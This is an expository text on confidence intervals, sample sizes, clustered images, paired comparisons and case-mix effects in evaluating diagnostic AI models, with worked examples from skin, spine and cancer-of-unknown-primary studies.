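p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wald formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, which may be far from the true accuracy. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy. Its midpoint is closer to 50% than the score is, as if the researchers had added about four cases, half right and half wrong.

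| Correct | Score | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 79% | 41% to 77% |
| 71% of 3,756 | 71% | 69.5% to 72.5% | 69.5% to 72.4% |

The two methods almost agree in the last row, which shows the top-one accuracy of Google's skin system. With ten cases, the Wald interval either goes above 100% or has zero width. A network with a true accuracy of 95% gets all ten cases right 60% of the time, and the Wald interval then contains only 100%, so it misses the true value.

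Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated many samples and counted how often each type of confidence interval contained the true value, a rate called coverage. The paper is about classifying text, but the same statistics apply to diagnostic networks. With fewer than 50 cases and high accuracy, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for small AI evaluations with right-or-wrong scores.

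*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) points out that the Wilson interval is biased toward 50% in small samples. For a network with a high score, this bias shifts the interval down, which is the cautious direction. Scores below 50% are common on hard cases, and for these the bias shifts the interval up, though the effect is small once there are a few hundred cases.

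### A test with ten cases

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a language model for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that lists possible diagnoses and runs offline on an ordinary laptop. They tested it on ten cases, one from each of ten categories. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight cases and in the top three in all ten. They report confidence intervals for both scores (49.0% to 94.3% and 72.2% to 100%) and warn that the results are only indicative, which many papers with larger tests fail to do.

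An earlier version of the model got seven of the ten right, so the apparent improvement from 70% to 80% is a difference of one case, as Walusimbi and colleagues also acknowledge. They cite a study in which seven general practitioners had a top-three accuracy of 82.1% on 200 written cases. If the ten cases were about as hard as those, a system no better than the doctors would get all ten right by that measure 14% of the time. Walusimbi and colleagues still conclude that the system is "a meaningful force multiplier" for Uganda's clinicians, but ten cases are too few to support that.

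Even with 60 cases, the confidence interval is wide. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) discusses a reported accuracy of 95.0% for a network that identifies autism from brain scans. If that means 57 correct out of 60 people, the Wilson interval is 86.3% to 98.3%, and one more mistake would lower the score to 93.3%.

### How many cases a test needs

Anglin calculated how many cases are needed for a 95% interval to reach a given precision. The figures below are for the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified Wilson interval calculated by adding two right and two wrong answers to the results and then applying the Wald formula.

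| True accuracy | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

A more accurate network needs fewer cases for an interval of the same width, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 100%. For the same reason, top-five accuracy usually has a narrower interval than top-one accuracy on the same cases. A team that chooses its sample size for top-five accuracy may have too few cases to estimate top-one accuracy precisely.

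### Rare conditions inside a large test

The sample size for accuracy on one condition is the number of patients who have it. The table shows top-one results from a hypothetical test of 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Correct | Share | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 600 | 540 | 90.0% | 87.3% to 92.2% |
| Psoriasis | 394 | 335 | 85.0% | 81.2% to 88.2% |
| Melanoma | 6 | 5 | 83.3% | 43.6% to 97.0% |
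| All patients | 1,000 | 880 | 88.0% | 85.8% to 89.9% |

The overall score is accurate to within about two points. The melanoma result is almost useless, since the network might miss more than half of all melanomas or hardly any. If its true sensitivity were 90%, measuring that to within five points would take 145 melanomas. At six melanomas per 1,000 patients, that means about 24,000 patients. The researchers could instead collect extra melanoma cases, which is much cheaper, but the overall score would then describe a different mix of patients.

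The uncertainty of the small groups carries over to average top-k sensitivity. If sᵢ is the sensitivity for condition i, nᵢ the number of patients with it and C the number of conditions, the standard error of the average is

√(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + … + s_C(1 − s_C)/n_C) / C

In the example, average top-one sensitivity is 86.1%, with a confidence interval of about ten points on either side. The six melanomas account for 98% of the variance (the squared standard error). The interval is approximate because it comes from a Wald-style calculation and the melanoma group has only six patients.

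### The bootstrap

Some scores, such as F1, have no simple formula for their standard error. For others, such as average top-k sensitivity, the formula is unreliable in small groups. Researchers often use the bootstrap instead:

1. From the n test cases, they draw n at random, returning each case to the pool before drawing the next. Some cases appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
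2. They compute the score on this resample, using the answers the network has already given.
3. They repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. They sort the results and keep the middle 95%. With 1,000 resamples, the interval runs from the 25th value to the 975th.

This version, the percentile bootstrap, has a weakness: a resample can only contain cases from the original test. If the network classified ten out of ten cases correctly, every resample scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval is as misleading as the Wald interval. If a large test had a single melanoma and the network classified it correctly, about 37% of the resamples would contain no melanoma, and the rest would all give a melanoma sensitivity of 100%.

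Anglin proposes adding one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer before resampling. In the simulations, this brought coverage to 95% or slightly more for every sample size and accuracy shown, including those where the ordinary percentile bootstrap fell well short.

### A large test of interval methods

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested these methods on real medical classifiers. They took the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 classification tasks, which covered skin photographs, X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound images, among others. For each of the 228 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw scores and treated it as the whole population, so they knew the true accuracy. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from 10 to 250 cases, computed the intervals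 for every set and counted how many contained the true value. For a few measures, they also drew larger sets of up to 5,000 cases.

A typical classification task needed about 250 cases for a confidence interval 0.1 wide, or five percentage points on either side. This is close to Anglin's figure of 245 for a true accuracy of 80%. With ten cases, the typical interval was about 0.5 wide.

An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. For ordinary accuracy, the percentile bootstrap reached about 94% coverage with 50 cases, but the Wilson interval for 40 correct out of 50 runs from 67% to 89%. Balanced accuracy (average top-one sensitivity) needed about three times as many cases to reach the same coverage, and about 1,000 cases for an interval 5 percentage points wide.

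A likely reason that balanced accuracy needs more cases than accuracy is that the smallest classes have few cases. André and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy pools the results for all the classes, which increases the effective sample size. That doesn't seem right for top-one accuracy, which uses each case exactly once, as balanced accuracy does. Their tasks had only two to six classes. A network that covers dozens of conditions, some with a handful of patients each, would probably need far more than three times as many cases.

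For accuracy scores from very small tests, the Wilson interval did best. With ten cases, its typical coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a more elaborate bootstrap. Above about 25 cases, the difference was too small to matter. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, so researchers who keep the default use the least reliable of these three methods for a ten-case test.

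No method worked well for every model and task. With 50 cases and the percentile bootstrap, all of the unusually poor results for accuracy came from imbalanced data, where some classes are much more common than others, as did 18 of the 23 unusually poor results for balanced accuracy. Diagnostic test sets are usually imbalanced, so their intervals may often be less reliable than the typical results suggest. The study took its true values from a fitted distribution, not a real population of patients, though the findings held when André and colleagues changed how they fitted it.

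### Several images from one patient

All of these formulas require independent cases, and images from one patient are not independent. If a network misreads one photograph of an unusual rash, it will probably misread the next one too. Suppose there are m images per patient and the correlation between the results for two images of the same patient is ρ. The variance of the score is then larger than for independent images by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

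design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. If 100 patients supply four images each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 400 images carry as much information as 160 independent ones. For a score of 80%, the Wald interval extends 6.2 points on either side instead of 3.9.

Taking more images of the same patients soon adds little information. As m grows, each patient's contribution approaches that of 1/ρ independent images. When ρ is 0.5, this limit is two, so the 100 patients can never supply more information than 200 independent images.

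Researchers can correct the bootstrap by drawing patients at random and keeping all of each patient's images together, which is called the cluster bootstrap. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the images within each chosen patient. Anglin found that the cluster bootstrap's intervals were still too narrow with 20 people who supplied about 30 items each. Their coverage was 91.7%, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap, with the invented answers described above included in both cases. The Wilson formula also worked well with the effective sample size, provided that it included a further correction for the small number of people.

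In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays to estimate how large a gap between groups of patients would arise by chance, first by counting every image as independent and then by resampling whole patients. Resampling whole patients typically made the chance gap 1.44 times as large for sensitivity and 2.14 times as large for the false positive rate (the share of images without a disease that the model flags). Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so a factor of 2.14 means that counting images overstated the amount of information by a factor of about 4.6.

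#### A study scored slice by slice

A study can include far more images than patients. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections*, used 18,705 CT slices from 157 patients, an average of 119 per patient. They trained the network on 90 patients and tested it on 37 others from the same hospital and 30 from a second hospital. They scored each slice individually, and the methods section describes no adjustment for slices from the same patient.

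At the second hospital, the network classified 98.3% of slices correctly, with a reported interval of 97.6% to 98.9%. Neighbouring slices are about a millimetre apart and look almost the same, so the real uncertainty must be larger. If the 30 patients had the average number of slices and the correlation between slices from the same patient (ρ) were only 0.1, the design effect would be 12.8. About 3,570 slices would then carry as much information as 279 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 96% to 99%. That would still be a very good result for these 30 patients, but 30 people can't represent the full variety of spinal infections, even with many slices from each.

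The study's results suggest that the errors were strongly clustered. On the 37 patients from the first hospital, the network wrongly flagged about one healthy slice in ten. Yu and colleagues also scored whole patients, counting a patient as infected if the network flagged any slice. If the errors had occurred at random, a person with 119 healthy slices would have had about 12 false alarms and almost no chance of being cleared. Yet the network cleared 99.2% of 127 people without an infection. So the false alarms must have been concentrated in the infected patients, perhaps in slices just beyond the edge of an infection.

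The slice results from the first hospital also contain an error. The paper gives a sensitivity of 96.2%, a specificity of 90.5% and an accuracy of 89.4%, but accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and can't be lower than both. The results for whole patients are easier to interpret. The network identified all 37 infected patients, which gives a Wilson interval of 91% to 100% for sensitivity.

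### Comparing two systems on the same cases

When two systems diagnose the same patients, checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. Both tend to succeed on the easy cases and fail on the hard ones, and those cases say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one system is right. If system A alone is right in b cases and system B alone in c, the test statistic is

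(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 means that a gap at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally accurate. Suppose A gets 410 of 500 cases right (82%) and B gets 400 (80%). The strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | Statistic | P value | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
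| 30 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.16 | −0.8 to 4.8 points |
| 60 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.34 | −2.1 to 6.1 points |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally accurate. A leads by two points in every row, but only the top row is good evidence that A is better. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't tell which row applies. McNemar's test works for top-five accuracy too. It also needs independent cases, so the evidence looks stronger than it is when the test is applied slice by slice, as Yu and colleagues did to compare their network with radiologists.

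For scores that aren't simple proportions, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They compute both systems' scores on each resample and collect the differences. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used 2,000 resamples on 524 cases and found no clear difference in AUC between a 27-billion-parameter language model and a related 4-billion-parameter one (P = 0.86).

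Comparing many systems raises the same problem as choosing the best of many models. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The same study used Holm's correction on a set of 30 comparisons. It multiplies the smallest P value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

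#### Showing that a system is not worse

A high P value doesn't show that two systems are equally good, because a small test can miss a large difference. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between skin types for any of eight models that read skin photographs, but they report that a gap typically had to exceed about 0.074 to be significant, so they could have missed a substantial disadvantage for one group. Yu and colleagues are less careful when they call their network's results for whole patients "equivalent" to the radiologists' because the P values were above 0.05.

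The proper way to support such a claim is with a non-inferiority test. Researchers first set a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. The new system is non-inferior if the whole interval for its lead over the old one lies above the negative of that margin. Suppose A in the table is the new system and the margin is two points, so the interval must lie above −2. A passes in the middle row, where the interval starts at −0.8, and narrowly fails in the bottom row, where it starts at −2.1. With a margin of five points, A would pass in all three rows.

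A generous margin therefore makes a non-inferiority test easy to pass. A system can be non-inferior and still clearly worse, for example if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −1.8 to −0.2 points and the margin is two points. The margin should come from a clinical judgement about how many extra missed diagnoses would be tolerable in return for the system's other benefits, such as speed. A single margin for overall accuracy is hard to justify, because losing two points on melanoma is much more serious than losing two points on mild rashes.

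Showing non-inferiority within a narrow margin also requires a large test. Suppose two systems are equally accurate overall, but only one of them is right in a share d of the cases. For a margin of δ, a test then needs about 7.84 × d / δ² cases to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. If d is 20%, that is about 630 cases for a margin of five percentage points and 3,920 for a margin of two.

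### How often published claims of superiority are weak

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classification and the rest about segmentation (outlining organs or lesions). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median test set for classification had 500 images, and the median lead in accuracy over the runner-up was 0.01, or five images out of 500.

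Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper with enough information, the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. The estimate depends on how often both methods were right on the same image, which the papers rarely report. So the researchers ran five kinds of network on 12 tasks of their own and assumed that the overlap in each paper matched the median from those runs, 67% of images.

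Suppose that, on a test set of 500 images, the winner is right on 75%, the runner-up on 74%, and both on 67%. The winner alone is then right on 40 images and the runner-up alone on 35. With no prior reason to favour either, the probability that the runner-up is at least as good as the winner is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it falls to about 5%. This matches the paper's conclusion that a lead of 0.01 needs a test set at least eight times the usual size.

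The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. A claim above these thresholds can still be true. At 6% it is very likely true, and even at 30% the new method is probably better. The analysis covers only 43 of the 126 classification papers, because the others lacked a separate test set or the necessary figures.

The assumed overlap is the weakest part of the method. If a new network is a small modification of an old one, the two will agree on more images than two unrelated networks would, so a lead of 0.01 is stronger evidence. However, the conclusion held when the researchers assumed a higher overlap of 83%. The true risk is also larger than the estimate, because the calculation treats every image as independent and can't account for authors who tried many versions on the test set and reported the best. On balance, the audit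 is good evidence that a lead of 0.01 on 500 images is too small to be convincing.

Confidence intervals would show this weakness, and the FDA asks manufacturers for them, but few researchers report them. In an earlier paper, *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers from the same meeting gave confidence intervals for model performance. They also warn that a large enough test can make a trivial improvement statistically significant. They suggest borrowing superiority margins from clinical trials, where a new treatment has to be better by a clinically relevant amount.

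### Errors that no interval includes

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were included in the test. It doesn't account for wrong labels, leakage or differences between the test patients and a clinic's own. In the Ugandan example, the ten cases came from the same hand-written templates as most of the training data. The interval of 49% to 94% therefore applies at best to new cases from those templates, and the range for real patients could be lower.

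Adding cases from the same source makes this problem worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the network's accuracy on that source and becomes less likely to include a different accuracy elsewhere. Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% on the kind of cases in the test but 75% on the patients of a particular clinic. With 100 test cases, the Wald interval is wide enough to include 75% about three times in four. With 400 cases it does so 29% of the time, and with 1,000 cases only 2% of the time.

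In large tests, these errors can outweigh chance. The interval for Google's skin system extends only 1.5 points on either side of its score, but the German panel of pathologists disagreed with 14.9% of the local diagnoses, and the networks that read fetal ultrasound lost a median of 6.4 points at new centres. *Beyond Anatomy* adds that a Wilson interval treats the trained network as fixed. The interval leaves out how much the score would change if the developers retrained the network, and any gain from picking the best of several models. To estimate these errors, researchers have to recheck a sample of the labels, repeat the training and test the network at other hospitals.

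## How case mix changes the score

A network can get different scores at two hospitals even if it recognises every disease equally well in both. The hospitals only have to differ in case mix, which means the conditions their patients have, the share of patients with each, and how severe and typical the cases are. As before, p is a condition's share of the patients, s is the network's top-k sensitivity for it and C is the number of conditions:

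top-k accuracy = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + p_C × s_C

### One model in two clinics

Suppose a model's top-one sensitivity is 0.95 for a common condition, 0.70 for an uncommon one and 0.30 for a rare one. Clinic A is a general practice, and Clinic B is a specialist clinic that sees the cases general practitioners find difficult.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Share in clinic A | Share × sensitivity | Share in clinic B | Share × sensitivity |
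|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 | 80% | 76.0% | 40% | 38.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.70 | 15% | 10.5% | 35% | 24.5% |
| Rare | 0.30 | 5% | 1.5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Top-one accuracy | | | 88% | | 70% |

The score is 18 points lower in clinic B, although the model is no worse at diagnosing any of the three conditions. Someone who read the two scores in separate papers could easily conclude that they came from two models, one good and one mediocre. A program that named the common condition for every patient would score 80% in clinic A, ten points more than the model scores in clinic B.

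Average top-one sensitivity is 65% in both clinics, so it is the better score for comparing models that researchers tested on different patients. However, it is a poor predictor of how accurate a model will be in either clinic.

### Reweighting a published score

If a paper gives the sensitivity for each condition, the staff of clinic B can estimate their own score from a test in clinic A. They multiply each condition's share of cases in their own records by its published sensitivity and add up the results. They can get the same answer by weighting each test case by its condition's share in their clinic divided by its share in the test. The weights are 0.5 for the common condition, 2.33 for the uncommon one and 5 for the rare one. Weighting also works for mean reciprocal rank and other scores that average over cases.

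A reweighted score is usually less precise than the original. Suppose clinic A's test included 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had the rare condition. The 95% confidence interval is about ±2 points around the original 88% and about ±4 points around the reweighted 70%. Those 50 patients account for 59% of the reweighted score's variance because each now counts five times.

A test also can't measure sensitivity for a condition that none of its patients had. If 10% of clinic B's patients had such conditions, the model might diagnose anywhere from none to all of them correctly, so the estimate of its accuracy there would be a range ten percentage points wide. If a paper reports only overall accuracy, readers can't reweight it for a different case mix.

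### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Reweighting changes each condition's share of the cases but keeps the model's sensitivity to it, so it assumes that the model recognises each condition equally well in both places. That assumption fails if a condition is milder, less typical or harder to photograph in one of them. A change in a test's sensitivity caused by such differences between patients is called a spectrum effect.

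Suppose 90% of the patients with the common condition in clinic A have typical cases, which the model recognises 98% of the time, and 10% have unusual cases, which it recognises 68% of the time. Its sensitivity for the condition there is then 0.95. In clinic B, half of the cases of the condition are unusual because general practitioners treat many of the typical ones themselves, so the sensitivity is 0.83. The model would then score 65% in clinic B, not the 70% calculated by reweighting.

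Poor image quality can lower sensitivity for every condition. A disease can also look different in different patients. Eczema, for example, usually looks red on pale skin but may look brown, purple or grey on dark skin.

Simple reweighting can be off by several points, as a large study of cancer cells shows. *Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes TORCH, a network that examines cells in fluid from the chest or abdomen and classifies them as benign or as coming from one of four groups of cancers. Over five test sets, it was right for 89% of the benign cases and 78% of the cancers. Benign cases made up 11% of the test set from Tianjin and 33% of the one from Suzhou. Using only these shares, the formula predicts top-one accuracies of 80% and 82%. The actual figures were 76.3% for Tianjin, about four points lower, and 87.4%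 for Suzhou, about five points higher. The mix of cancers also differed between the two hospitals, so a finer breakdown might explain part of the gap.

### A skin model at Stanford

The Stanford skin study by Rikhye's team, cited above, tried to measure how much of a drop in accuracy came from case mix. It used a newer model related to Google's skin system, trained on 41,290 cases, that ranked 419 conditions. The researchers tested it on cases from an electronic consultation service at Stanford Health Care, which had supplied no training data. Clinicians had taken the photographs for 1,681 patients, and 587 patients had taken their own. A panel of three dermatologists provided the reference standard.

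On held-out cases from its original sources, the model had a top-three accuracy of 82.6%. On Stanford cases, it scored 73.6% on clinicians' photographs (9 points lower) and 70.7% on patients' photographs (12 points lower). The Stanford cases included more infections, such as tinea and shingles, while the development cases included more eczema, acne, psoriasis and moles.

The researchers then drew 500 cases from each Stanford group so that the mix of conditions matched the development data. The table shows top-three accuracy before and after matching.

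| | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original mix | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Model, matched mix | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Stanford dermatologists, original mix | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Stanford dermatologists, matched mix | 77.3% | 88.9% |

Matching the case mix removed the whole gap for clinicians' photographs and about 70% of it for patients' photographs. The matched cases contained more of the conditions the model had seen often in training. The dermatologists' scores hardly changed, so the cases weren't simply easier. The paper concludes from this that the distribution of conditions is the main source of the model's errors at a new site.

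The reverse comparison makes that conclusion less certain. When the researchers resampled the held-out development cases to match Stanford's mix, the score fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%. By this calculation, the mix explains 3.7 points, or 30% to 40% of the gap. If the model had recognised each condition equally well in both sets of cases, the two methods would have given the same answer, apart from chance. They differ because the first uses the model's sensitivities at Stanford and the second uses those on the development cases.

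Chance may account for some of the disagreement, since the confidence intervals for the resampled scores are six to twelve points wide. The researchers also matched cases only on 29 broad categories of condition, so the mix within each category could still differ. Case mix clearly mattered, but it could explain anywhere from about a third of the gap to all of it.

#### Adjusting the model to the new mix

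A classifier learns from its training data how common each condition is, and this affects its ranking. The standard correction multiplies each condition's probability by its share of cases in the new clinic divided by its share in the training data. In the earlier example of a scaly patch, the model gave eczema 0.48 and tinea 0.27. If eczema is half as common in the new clinic as in the training data and tinea is twice as common, the figures become 0.24 and 0.54 (before rescaling to sum to 1), and tinea ranks first.

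Rikhye's team used a related method, adjusting the model's scores for each category of condition on 20% of the Stanford cases and testing the result on the other 80%. Top-three accuracy rose by 4 points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients' photographs. The paper attributes this gain solely to information about the distribution of conditions. But fitting the adjustment also required the model's scores on several hundred labelled Stanford cases, which a clinic could not get from a table of how common each disease is.

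Adding Stanford cases to the training data helped more, especially cases of conditions with few examples in the original data. Top-three accuracy then rose by about 13% in both groups, and retraining only the last layer of the network worked about as well as retraining all of it. A clinic with a few hundred labelled cases could therefore improve a model by retraining only its last layer. The improved score would apply to that clinic, and the model could lose accuracy if another clinic used it.

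### How test sets get an unnatural mix

Few test sets match the case mix of any real clinic. Some researchers deliberately include equal numbers of each type of disease. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 mouth lesions from three university clinics in Egypt, with 60 in each of five groups: malignant, benign, inflammatory, reactive and infectious. With the best of three prompts, the model had a top-one accuracy of 55% and a top-three accuracy of 82%. Two specialists had a combined top-one accuracy of 61%.

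Hassanein and colleagues describe the patients as consecutive, which normally means that every eligible patient was included in order of arrival. Even if the five groups were equally common in the clinics, 300 consecutive patients would split into exactly 60 per group only about once in 64,000 studies. A quota or some other selection almost certainly produced the equal group sizes.

Testing a model on equal numbers of each type of lesion is a sensible way to measure how well it recognises each type, but the overall score applies to a clinic where one lesion in five is malignant. The malignant share is far lower in an ordinary dental practice, so a dentist would need the model's sensitivity for each of the five types to estimate its score there.

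The study also set targets for how many easy, medium and hard cases to include. In a pilot with 20 cases, the model was right on about 68% of the easy ones, 55% of the medium ones and 49% of the hard ones. These figures are very rough, but they show how the targets can change a score. At these rates, the final mix of 84 easy, 108 medium and 108 hard cases would give a score of 56%, while a clinic's mix of 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard cases would give 62%.

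Many tests also overrepresent rare diseases. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual or instructive, so a test built from them, like the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions in Microsoft's stress tests, has few ordinary patients. A model can score higher on such a test by favouring rare diagnoses, which would make it less accurate in general practice. Researchers sometimes add rare conditions on purpose, as Google's did when comparing its skin system with clinicians.

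Leaving out unclear cases usually raises the score. Hassanein and colleagues excluded 25 patients for poor photographs and 15 for inconclusive biopsies. In the Stanford study, all three dermatologists on the panel disagreed in about 41% of the cases with clinicians' photographs. Excluding those cases would have raised the model's top-three accuracy by about six points and the Stanford dermatologists' by about nine.

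Many studies include only patients with a confirmed diagnosis. For example, every patient in the Egyptian study had a biopsy, but dentists usually diagnose thrush and cold sores without one, so the infections in that test were probably unusual or puzzling cases. A study can also lose cases when participants drop out, as happened with SymptomAI.

If researchers can confirm the diagnosis for a share v of the patients, and the model is right for a share a of those, its accuracy over all patients is between v × a and v × a + (1 − v). This range is 10 percentage points wide if they can confirm 90% of the diagnoses and 60 points wide if they can confirm only 40%.

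### Cancers whose origin nobody can find

Selection by confirmed diagnosis is hardest to avoid when a network is meant for patients whose diagnosis doctors can't confirm. In cancer of unknown primary, doctors find a cancer that has spread but can't find where it began (the primary tumour), and many treatments depend on that site. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Diagnostics and Therapeutics for Cancer of Unknown Primary*, report that doctors eventually find the primary tumour in about 4% to 25% of these patients.

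TOAD (Tumour Origin Assessment via Deep Learning) is a network that ranks 18 possible origins of a tumour, using a microscope slide of the tumour and the patient's sex. In the final version of the study, its top-one accuracy was 83% and its top-three accuracy was 96% on held-out slides from patients whose primary tumour was known. An earlier version, *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), has slightly different totals and breaks the results down as follows.

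| Group | Cases | Top-one | Top-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out slides, primary known | 4,932 | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| Metastases only, primary known | 882 | 62.6% | 84.9% |
| Metastases that needed five or more special stains | 200 | 56.0% | 79.0% |
| Unknown primary, doctors later fairly certain of the origin | 185 | 57.3% | 81.6% |
| Unknown primary, doctors uncertain of the origin | 105 | 37.1% | 61.9% |

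The score in the first row is high mainly because 82% of the slides came from primary tumours. TOAD's accuracy on those slides works out at about 88%, compared with 63% for metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere). Patients with an unknown primary have only metastases to examine, so 63% is the better forecast for them, even before any other adjustment.

The third row shows a spectrum effect. Pathologists use special stains to work out where a tumour came from, and difficult cases need more stains. TOAD was right for 65.9% of the metastases that had needed no stains and 56.0% of those that had needed five or more. Tumours of unknown primary are at the difficult end, since pathologists could not identify the origin of any of them from the standard slide alone.

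#### What the researchers could check

For the final version, the researchers reviewed the records of 743 patients who had been diagnosed with cancer of unknown primary. Doctors had later recorded a likely origin for 317 of these patients. TOAD's first answer matched that origin in 61% of the 317, and one of its first three answers matched it in 82%.

The review *Integrating artificial intelligence into cancers of unknown primary diagnosis and treatment* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the 61% as top-one accuracy. It is better described as agreement with the doctors' conclusions, which could be wrong. If the doctors were right about 80% of the 317 patients, TOAD's true accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 81%, depending on how many of their mistakes it shared.

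Lu and colleagues also found that agreement rose with the strength of the evidence, from 37.1% where doctors were uncertain to 57.3% where they were fairly certain. Agreement was 75.5% for the 53 patients where TOAD gave its first answer a probability of at least 0.9. Both patterns suggest that TOAD detects real signs of a tumour's origin. The first pattern is harder to interpret because the uncertain cases probably had more wrong labels and were also harder to diagnose.

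The researchers could not score the other 426 patients, who had no recorded origin. Even if all 317 recorded origins were right, TOAD's top-one accuracy over all 743 patients could be anywhere from 26% to 83%. The unscored patients may also have a different kind of disease. Zhao and colleagues describe one theory in which the primary tumour disappears before anyone can detect it, and another in which it never forms.

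### What later studies of tumour origin added

Most later networks also lack evidence from patients with an unknown primary. Chen and colleagues' tables cover 27 models that predict a tumour's origin from genetic data, scans or slides, and list no test on such patients for 20 of them. Where researchers did run such a test, accuracy was often much lower than on tumours of known origin. CUPL, a model that uses the tumour's whole genome, was right for about 90% of known tumours but only 58% of 141 patients with an unknown primary. A similar model, CUPPA, was right for 84% of known tumours and 68% of 72 patients with an unknown primary.

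Chen and colleagues suggest two causes. Public collections contain mostly common cancers, while rare types make up a larger share of cancers of unknown primary, so the case mix differs. Cancers can also change biologically as they spread, which would lower the sensitivities themselves. Their table wrongly gives TORCH a top-one accuracy of 78.8% on 391 patients with an unknown primary. That figure comes from Tian and colleagues' comparison of TORCH with pathologists on 495 images, which included 162 benign cases.

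The share of high-confidence predictions can signal a change in case mix without any labels. ecancer's *AI model predicts primary source of cancer using gene sequencing data* reports that the gene-based model OncoNPC made high-confidence predictions for 65% of the tumours of known type, and that 95% of those predictions were right. Among 971 tumours of unknown origin, it made high-confidence predictions for only 41%. The drop suggests that the new patients differed from the earlier ones, but it can't show how often the high-confidence predictions were right. ESMO's *OncoNPC classifier identifies CUP subgroups sharing characteristics with predicted primaries* reports that the model's prediction matched at least one origin that pathologists suspected in 51.9% of the unknown cases.

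Specialising in one kind of cancer seems to help, although the evidence from unknown cases is thin. In *Deepath-SCC*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on squamous cell cancers, which look much alike wherever they start. It was right for 92.1% of primary tumours and 85.1% of metastases. But the test left out slides with too little tumour tissue, which removed 14% of the primary tumours and 20% of the metastases. If those slides counted as failures, the scores would be 79% for primary tumours and 68% for metastases.

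The researchers also tested the network on 16 patients whose primary tumour was unknown at first but whose diagnosis was later confirmed. The network was right for 12, with a Wilson interval of 50% to 90%, and a 90-gene test was right for 15. These patients may not be typical of those whose primary tumour is never found. *Integrative cfDNA profiling from low-pass whole-genome sequencing enables tissue-of-origin prediction in cancer* reports a similar result for a blood test, which matched the origin doctors had inferred in 11 of 15 patients.

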